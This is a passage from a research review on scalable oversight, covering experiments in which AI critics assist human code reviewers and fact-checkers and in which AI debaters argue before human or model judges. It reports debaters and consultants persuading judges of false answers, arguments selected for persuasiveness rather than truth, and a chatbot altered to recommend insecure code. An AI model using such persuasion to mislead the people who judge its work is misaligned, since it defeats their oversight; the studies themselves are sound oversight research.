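| Invented example | Faulty programs rejected (of 20) | Sound programs rejected (of 80) | Right verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 8 | 4 | 84 |
| With a cautious critic | 12 | 6 | 86 |
| With an eager critic | 17 | 20 | 77 |

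With the eager critic, the reviewer catches 9 more faulty programs, which more than doubles the number caught. But the reviewer also believes 16 more false alarms, so accuracy falls from 84% to 77%. This critic would still rank first in an experiment that counted only the bugs found.

Which critic is best depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If half of the programs were faulty and the reviewer rejected the same shares of faulty and sound programs as before, the reviewer would reach 80 right verdicts with the eager critic, about 76 with the cautious critic and 68 with neither. In the original example, switching from the cautious critic to the eager one catches 5 more faults but rejects 14 more sound programs. The switch is worthwhile if missing a fault does more than 2.8 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it easily might in security code.

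If the verdicts are used to train another model, the harm from false objections is harder to estimate. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, because testing this directly was too expensive. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a reversed arrangement, in which trained people criticised a model's video captions. Models trained on the results did better when the critiques were accurate as well as complete, so false objections probably do some harm in training too.

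McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment on whether critiques make people's verdicts more accurate. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed all its tests and one that failed, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. The team suspected that the comparison was unfair to the critic, because they had generated a great many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool people, but allowed only one critique of each. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. Still, a developer who wants help catching a model's most convincing mistakes faces the same imbalance, because training also searches through many attempts.

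### What critics catch and what readers like

Many recent studies of critics don't measure a reviewer's accuracy, and some test only the critic. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while all of them together caught 93. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a lower detection rate than Litvak's best system, 45% to 50% of the errors injected into real papers. The rate differed little whether the other errors in the same copy were subtle or blatant.

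Litvak did not count false alarms. Pooling the systems would also pool their mistaken objections, and an editor who received them all might end up like the reviewer with the eager critic.

Other evidence comes from people's opinions of the critiques. After a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, respondents praised the reviews' thoroughness and said they flagged technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed. They also complained that the reviews were too long and worried that they could mislead decision-makers (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One noted that an AI reviewer was the only one to question a contradiction about whether a device had a protective coating.

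*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that software developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred a tool that showed them an AI review at the start to one that answered questions on demand. In research design, *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates participants reasoning through a draft survey and generates critiques from their reasoning. For a survey question about trust in scientists, the simulation suggested that a scientist would read it as a question about their own group. Twelve researchers tried the system on their own studies and found it useful.

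These opinions are worth having, since reviewers won't use a critic they dislike, but they don't show that the critiques are right.

### Did the reviewers become more accurate?

Experiments with known errors are less encouraging. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs, in 12 small programs. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developer worked alone in a third of the reviews and started with a review by GPT-4 in another third.

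Developers who reviewed code alone and those who started from a GPT-4 review both found a median of 50% of the planted problems. GPT-4's reviews already listed 42% of them on average, so the developers who started from one added very little. They kept 89% of GPT-4's points and mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. Across 24 reviews in each group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone. The AI-assisted reviews listed more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

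This result shows how a critic can find real faults without improving the final review. The developers seem to have relied on GPT-4's search instead of doing their own. A better critic might have changed the outcome. In the remaining reviews, the team simulated one by giving developers a complete list of the planted problems and presenting it as machine-made. Developers then usually reported every problem, but they saved no time because they still had to check each comment against the code.

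Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, found small gains from AI critiques on exam questions that were too hard for most of their 32 participants. Participants first answered with access to two AI solutions. In a separate condition, they then also saw two AI critiques of those solutions. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Questions and model | Two AI answers | Answers and critiques | Answers, critiques, and critiques of the critiques |
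|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, 7B | 59% | 67% | 64% |

The first set of critiques raised accuracy by 1.6 to 7.8 percentage points. Scores move in steps of about 1.6 points, which suggests that the smallest gain is a single question. A further layer of criticism lowered accuracy in all three comparisons. People were more accurate than the critiques they read, which were right only 48% to 62% of the time, so they weren't simply copying them.

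The largest of these accuracy studies, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Its AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. Working alone, the assistant judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater.

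The team kept the assistant's verdict where it was confident and gave people the 280 sentences where it was not. On those sentences, a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. The researchers then tested ten versions of the assistant's output. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped people when the assistant was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. With this help, accuracy over the whole set rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. If the confident verdicts stayed the same, people must have judged roughly 85% of the 280 sentences correctly.

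### When reviewers lean on the critic

Showing people the assistant's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that critiques carry this risk, because a reviewer given a persuasive explanation may always defer to it and add nothing. In the fact-checking experiment, deferring was harmful because the assistant was less accurate than people on the sentences they had to judge. On the sentences where it was confident, the assistant was right about 92% of the time, and an average rater would have done better by copying it. Over-reliance therefore does the most harm on the cases a sensible developer would send to a person.

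A critique normally includes both a verdict that something is wrong and the evidence for it. The results of Jain and colleagues suggest putting the evidence first, such as the line of code and an input to try. That may be impossible when the objection rests on a long argument, because the explanation is then all there is to show.

People also seem inclined to accept work that looks finished, even without a persuasive critic. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants checked AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. They generally did worse on the tasks with errors. Of the prompts meant to make them think harder, one about the plan's assumptions led to the highest accuracy, while participants given a "what if" prompt were slightly less accurate than those given no prompt. Most of these differences were not statistically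 significant.

A warning may not be enough either. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 76 developers used a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend an insecure method. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame their reliance on ChatGPT. The same paper also describes 17 professional developers who used an AI tool that flagged security flaws. Only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems, and a reviewer who sees that many bad alerts may well develop the opposite problem and start ignoring the good ones.

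Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own. The reviewer would still search independently, and the AI could add what they missed. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Zhou's model behaved similarly when it acted as judge. However, this approach takes longer because the reviewer does a full review and then checks the AI's comments.

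Even well-designed help may stop working. As the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study improved with practice, the quoted evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate. A critic that helps new reviewers could therefore harm experienced ones, and a test on first-time participants wouldn't reveal that harm.

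## Does debate help when the debaters hold evidence the judge cannot see?

The reviewers in those experiments could usually read everything the critic had read, so anyone who distrusted a critique could ignore it and look for faults themselves. Researchers want debate to work for judges who can't do this. Four papers published between 2022 and 2024 tested debate in this setting with QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters read the whole story, while the judge sees little or none of it beyond the passages the debaters quote. For each question, the researchers keep only the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and assign one to each debater.

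Hiding the story from the judge simulates a gap in expertise. The judge can't check what the debaters know about the plot, much as a patient can't check most of what a surgeon knows. Fiction works well for this because general knowledge doesn't help the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges gave their odds before each debate, and in 91% of cases they put both answers between 45% and 55%. But the design reproduces only one kind of expertise, which is having information the judge lacks. The judge could follow any argument about the story after reading it, whereas a layperson might read a whole mathematical proof and still not understand it.

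One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers on both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine warns that its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer inferred that the masters were bounty hunters, who usually want their captives unharmed. The other writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted another line, in which the machine explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. A judge without the story can't confirm that it never mentions bounty hunters, but can see that the second quotation fits the correct answer better.

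### Two early failures

That exchange comes from the second of two experiments at New York University. The first is reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers paid 14 freelance writers to argue for assigned answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and was supported by one to three short extracts. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

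The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. Some had nothing else, some also saw the extracts, and some saw both the extracts and the arguments. On about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting. Accuracy on these was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

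The failure may have happened because neither writer had answered the other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. This time they used 16 judges, the better half of a group of 32, who had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain.

| Share of verdicts | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
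|---|---|---|---|
| Story and extracts, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| With opening arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| With arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The differences were not statistically significant, but judges did worse with the arguments, so a large benefit is unlikely. When the team changed the bonuses so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, judges abstained more often and the arguments were no longer associated with extra mistakes.

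### Debaters from a university team

Michael and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier experiments, hid the story from the judge. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debating team, to both debate and judge. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could see that they were copied accurately. The judge could ask questions after every round and decided when to end the debate.

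The judge's score rewarded both accuracy and speed:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who stopped at 90% confidence after two extra rounds would score −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting the probability they believe.

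The baseline was consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and could write twice as much per turn as one debater. The team also ran debate and consultancy with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, but people judged every session. The standard errors below are calculated from the number of sessions.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Approximate standard error |
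|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 3 points |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 4 points |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 5 points |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.04). A rough 95% interval for the advantage runs from zero to 21 points, so debate probably helped, but the data are too imprecise to show whether it helped a little or a lot. The team also introduced consultancy four months after it began collecting debates, when a somewhat different group was taking part. The result remained barely significant in a check for differences between judges (p = 0.049).

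With GPT-4, debate showed no advantage over consultancy, though the sample was too small to rule out a 10-point advantage. Consultancy did well because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. It fooled the judge only 13% of the time when it argued for one, compared with 40% for human consultants. A better liar would have made consultancy look worse. Judges made more mistakes (26%) when GPT-4 argued for the right answer, perhaps because they found it easier to recognise a bad lie than to trust an honest case.

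### Model debaters chosen for persuasiveness

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the first clearly positive results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds with up to 150 words each per turn, while a consultant had 300. A program marked a quotation as verified only if its words exactly matched the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. This check catches invented quotations, but a debater can still quote a real line out of context.

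The team recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, not for their accuracy. These 21 gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo also judged, without access to the story.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

About half the human verdicts came from consultancy and half from debate, so each of those two percentages would have a standard error of about 2 points if the verdicts were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the same people answered the same questions. Debate's advantage was statistically significant both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could take part (p = 0.048). The figure for humans who saw only the question comes from a separate set of 24 questions. For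 the model judge, debate also beat consultancy on a larger set of 400 questions.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, mainly by a method called best-of-N. The debater writes N versions of its next argument (16 in the experiments with human judges), and another model, which can't see the story, estimates how likely each version is to persuade a judge. The debater then uses the version with the highest estimate. The selecting model didn't have the answer key, so it chose arguments for persuasiveness rather than truth.

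To see what this did, the team held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection. It rated them with the Elo system used in chess, in which a debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with this probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Across the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141 and Claude 2.1 without selection was rated 0, so GPT-4-Turbo should win about 69% of their debates when each argues both sides equally often.

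Being more persuasive helped debaters more when they defended the correct answer than when they defended the wrong one. When each debater faced a copy of itself, three different model judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. In consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness made judges less accurate. A persuasive consultant can find the best quotation for a false answer, and there is no opponent to find the line that contradicts it.

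### Why did the later experiments succeed?

Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who already have the story and the relevant extracts. The later experiments by Michael and colleagues tested whether an opponent helps people who would otherwise hear only one side. The results would not conflict if debate helped only the second group.

Judges' access to the story is probably the most important difference in the design. Judges who can search the text have less reason to listen to the debaters, and some in the single-turn experiment stopped listening. Without the story, judges have to depend on what the debaters show them.

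The length of the debate and questioning of the debaters seem to matter less. The model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments did best after only one or two rounds, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained debaters on QuALITY, found one-turn debates as useful as two-turn debates. Michael and colleagues suggest, however, that open-ended debates discourage lying, because there could always be another round in which the opponent exposes the lie. Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could speak to the debaters, and a model judge became less accurate when another model asked questions during the debate.

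Verified quotations can't explain the change either, because the extracts in the 2022 experiments were also genuine. But verified quotations do seem necessary when the judge can't see the story. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only the arguments, their model judge became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, since a debater could invent a plot that suited its answer.

The debaters' skill is harder to assess. The writers in the two-turn experiment were professionals, and the researchers rated their arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing probably doesn't explain the failure. GPT-4 was clearly a poor debater in 2023. Michael and colleagues found that 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the human debaters. Yet debate still beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges, which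 used a similar version of GPT-4 without best-of-N. Better prompts may explain the difference, or the earlier GPT-4 result may have been partly chance.

### Better reasoning, or just better quotations?

These results may mean that debaters help only by finding the right lines in a story the judge can't search, in which case their arguments are unnecessary. The single-turn experiment fits this explanation, because extracts raised accuracy and arguments did not. In a test by Khan and colleagues, a model judge was also more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, because the arguments helped the debater on the wrong side more than the one on the right side. Of the 16 human judges who returned a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

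If debate also improved the judge's reasoning, it should still help when the judge can read the text, but it did not in the two-turn experiment. Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten benchmarks with nothing hidden from the judge, and it beat other ways of using the same model on only one.

In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, often leaving out a line from the story that would have settled the question. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

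However, showing the judge more text is not enough. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%, but their judges were less accurate. What the consultants left out mattered more than how much they quoted. An opponent who wants to win has a reason to look for the omitted lines, just as the honest player in the digit game had a reason to reveal the pixels that the liar avoided.

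The deflationary reading therefore seems mostly right about how these judges benefited, but it doesn't make the opponent redundant. Researchers could test how much the contest itself contributes by comparing the debaters' quotations with the same amount of text chosen by a neutral reader. If judges did just as well with the neutral selection, a good search tool could replace the debate. But using an AI as the neutral reader would bring back the original problem, because the developer would have to know that it was neutral.

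In many real tasks, finding evidence is a large part of the work. An AI system might have read 10,000 pages of medical records or source code that its supervisor will never open, and an opponent that finds the one damaging page would be useful even if it explained that page badly. The results are much less informative about questions where the supervisor has every relevant page but can't work out what follows from them.

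### When the assigned debater gives up

An assigned debater has to try to win even when its side is false, but Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when arguing for a wrong answer, probably because RLHF had trained them to be honest. On datasets such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, false answers are hard to defend plausibly, and rewording the prompts didn't solve the problem. Concessions were rarer on QuALITY, because a long story usually contains lines that can make a tempting wrong answer look right. Even there, rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of the questions.

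A debater is more likely to concede if its prompt reveals that its answer is wrong. Khan and colleagues warn that if the debater on the wrong side always concedes, the judge will be right every time but the protocol will be useless. Suppose researchers tell one debater in each of 100 debates that its answer is false, and it concedes. The judge gets all 100 questions right, but only because the researchers passed on the answers through their prompts, which nobody could do outside the experiment, where the right answers aren't known.

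Giving both debaters the same prompt removes that leak, but a problem remains if two copies of a model share an opinion and the one assigned to the other side always concedes. The judge then learns nothing beyond that opinion. If the model is right on 70 of the 100 questions, so is the judge, and the developer could have skipped the debate and asked the model directly.

Khan and colleagues recommend giving both debaters the same prompt and improving them based on their win rate when they argue each side equally often. Judge accuracy is a misleading target for improving debaters because it can rise when the debater arguing for the wrong answer gets worse.

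Some of this reluctance may have remained in the main experiments and helped the correct side. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because selection made wrong consultants more persuasive relative to right ones, so these models could mislead a judge when unopposed. Khan and colleagues caution that debate might not work with deliberately deceptive models, since they tested only models that RLHF had inclined toward honesty.

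Sincerity can therefore undermine assigned dissent. A debater that concedes may be reporting its honest opinion, but it leaves the other side's case untested. If that opinion is mistaken, the judge accepts a wrong case that was never tested. A developer can check for this by counting concessions and measuring how often the debater wins from each side.

### When is an assigned opponent worth having?

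Debaters with assigned sides helped judges in these experiments, even though one debater in every pair defended a false answer. The figures from Michael and colleagues suggest that the benefit came from cases where a lone consultant would have argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant did so. If consultants argued for the wrong answer in exactly half of the sessions, judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct one. In debate, where judges always heard both sides, they were right 84% of the time.

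Adding an opponent therefore raised the judge's accuracy by about 24 points when the consultant was wrong and lowered it by about 4 points when the consultant was right. Debate is much more accurate overall if consultants are right half the time. But if they were right 90% of the time, consultancy would reach about 85% accuracy and debate would have no advantage. On these figures, the two are equally accurate when consultants are right about 86% of the time.

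The calculation is rough, because the samples were small and the 88% is an inference. It also assumes that judges would distrust a usually reliable consultant as much as one who is wrong half the time. They would probably trust the reliable consultant more, so consultancy would match debate sooner. A developer whose model is already right on most questions should therefore compare debate with open consultancy before adding an opponent.

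Later experiments have kept different parts of the QuALITY design. The self-play experiment kept the stories and the assigned answers but trained its debaters to win. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues kept the three-round format in their 2024 experiments. Elasky and colleagues dropped the fixed opposition. In their programming tasks, the judge could read the whole program, and so could check an objection against the code or reach a verdict without using the criticism.

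## Does debate help when nothing is hidden from the judge?

A judge who can read everything the debaters can read could ignore them and answer alone, so debate is worthwhile only if the judge does better with it. Kenton and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 on nine sets of questions, where each question had one right answer and one wrong one. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, as in the QuALITY experiments. In the other six, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Those sets covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, mathematics, formal logic, and college questions with images.

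The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 and argued assigned sides. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy was an easy baseline to beat because the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time. Compared with judges who answered alone, the results were mixed. On the text questions with nothing hidden, Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse after reading a debate. GPT-3.5 did slightly better, though the gain was barely significant (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change. Kenton and colleagues consider these last two judges the most informative, since Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from.

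When there was an article, all the judges, including the weak ones, did best by reading it directly, so debate was only a substitute for access to the text.

All of these models are long out of date, and the judges may have been poorly prepared to weigh two opposed arguments, since developers train and test models mostly on answering questions. Telling the judges to reason step by step before their verdict did not improve their accuracy and sometimes reduced it, possibly because a weak judge relied on its own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the transcript.

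Kenton and colleagues also studied what happens when the stronger model picks its side, by selecting the transcripts in which its assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the model's choice was right 84% of the time. In open consultancy, judges mostly accepted the choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Because right choices were about five times as common, each percentage point of accuracy lost on them cancelled about five points gained on the wrong ones. Overall accuracy was therefore about the same in both formats for the strongest judge, and lower in open debate for the weaker ones. Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage in open debate for training, where accepting a wrong answer means rewarding a mistake.

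The evidence is less clear on how debate fares as the gap in ability widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated many models separately as debaters and as judges, then compared the ratings with the models' general ability on a public leaderboard. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating a judge as debaters. This is mildly encouraging, although more capable judges also know more of the answers to begin with.

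They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above its overseer. They put it at 51.7% for debate, and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games, such as spotting a backdoor hidden in a program. The debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses at random is right in half of all two-sided debates. A player who acts at random almost never wins the other games, so debate's lead is mostly an artefact of the scoring.

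### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues found the clearest gains from debate when nothing was hidden from the judge. Their judge had to decide whether a proposer's answer was right, and their critic was free to agree with the proposer. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In each of five pairings, a stronger model was both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge. The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic.

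They scored the judges by macro-F1, which affects how large the gains look. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all of them is 60% accurate but can't tell right from wrong. F1 measures how well a judge picks out answers of one kind:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For right answers, this judge has 60 hits, 40 false alarms and no misses, so its F1 score is 120/160, or 0.75. For wrong answers it has no hits, so its F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, here 0.375. A judge who accepted 50 of the 60 right answers and rejected 20 of the 40 wrong ones would be 70% accurate and have a macro-F1 of 0.67.

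*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by the same team (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), added mathematics problems, which brought the number of pairings to eight. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in four formats.

| Task, stronger model / judge | Answer alone | Answer and proposer's defence | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
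| Code, gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
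| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On three of the original five pairings, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. On the other two, it made no significant difference. One of the three gains shrank when the team gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge a simpler prompt. The judge's consultancy score rose, and debate's advantage on code fell to 7 points, which was still significant. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected hardly any more right answers.

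A commenter on the post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split. In the example above, a judge who tossed a coin for each answer would score about 0.5, well above the 0.375 of a judge who accepted everything, though neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so debate could score higher just by making them accept fewer. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for the stronger Qwen pairing on code, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Both judges in the example score zero on this measure, but debate's gains remained significant, so the effect is real, though smaller than macro-F1 suggests.

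The mathematics results show a different problem with using consultancy as the baseline. Debate raised the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 by about 6 points over consultancy, but that judge scored just as well when it saw only the answer. The proposer's defence had made the judge too agreeable, and the critic only reversed that effect. The team counts five of the eight pairings as successes, but only four show a gain of more than about a point over a judge that sees only the answer, all of them with the more capable models.

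### When does the judge gain from the critic?

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

They measured the gap in ability by scoring the critic's decisions to agree or disagree the same way they scored the judge's verdicts. In the three successful pairings, the critic scored well above the judge. In the other two it scored about the same, slightly below the judge for gpt-oss and 0.7 points above it for the weaker Qwen pairing. Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, which supports the view that criticism is easier than authorship. But this was equally true in the pairings that gained nothing, so it did not predict which pairings would succeed. To help, a critic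 has to be better at checking answers than the judge is.

The team reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked something out for itself. With a critic present, judges in the successful pairings did so in 91–100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges treated the critic's disagreement as testimony and reported it.

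The team acknowledges that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell from the data whether either condition would be enough alone. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models, so something else about those models could explain the results.

The successful judges also may not have done much checking. After reading the critic, their scores came within 3 points of the critic's own, as would be expected if they had copied its verdict. Elasky and colleagues write that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to verify. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, since critics tend to go wrong on hard questions.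 But a judge can work through an example and still adopt the critic's conclusion.

If the judge agrees with the critic, a developer could drop the judge and use the critic's verdict as the reward. The judge is needed only when the critic is wrong or can't be trusted, and these experiments hardly test that. No critic had been trained to win, and each was free to agree. The commenter similarly complained that the set-up sounded less like adversarial debate than like a grader with extra support. The results show that a weak judge can use good advice, which is useful, but oversight also requires the judge to reject bad advice.

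Rebuttals made little difference on the three successful pairings. Judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening scored about the same as judges who read the full debate, and the two formats led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. A developer who wants a verdict at answering time can therefore save money by asking for a single critique.

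This fits less well with the theory of debate, in which successive rounds narrow a dispute to a single point, such as one line of a ledger. That narrowing doesn't seem to happen here. Perhaps a single test input or grid is usually enough to expose a wrong answer on these tasks, which leaves nothing to narrow down. Or perhaps models that haven't been trained to debate can't make use of the later rounds.

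### People who already have an opinion

The judges so far were models, and the experimenters didn't ask what they believed before the debate. Two studies used human judges and did ask this. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. For each of a series of factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, they answered true or false and rated their confidence. They then read and questioned either two GPT-4o debaters with opposing sides or one GPT-4o consultant, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. After three rounds they answered again.

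Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views gained 6.9 points from debate and lost 7.4 from consultancy. Sceptics gained from both, and for them debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant. The two groups were almost equally accurate before debate, at 64.2% and 62.0%, so sceptical views about the pandemic barely predicted who would misjudge a particular claim. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hard factual questions than about overcoming bias.

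Judges' answers depended heavily on which side a lone consultant took. The breakdown by session implies that they were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. About half of the judges who began with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it. On these figures, consultancy would match debate if the consultant argued for the correct answer about 70% of the time. A consultant that could choose its side might well manage that, especially since the researchers gave their debaters and consultants relevant scientific sources. The study also doesn't quite belong with those that hide nothing, because the judges could see the claim but relied on the AI to report the research.

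Debate also made people's confidence more reliable, though not by much. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after hearing only one adviser they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

### Ten unfamiliar technologies

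In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues used topics on which most people have only weak opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Each pair followed from a broader belief. For example, people who think that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to believe that the United States funded exploratory research on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and then gave up. In fact, it banned such flights. The team recruited about 690 people for five experiments and kept the responses of 507 after exclusions. In each experiment, roughly half of the remaining participants held the correct broader belief. The team told participants not to look anything up.

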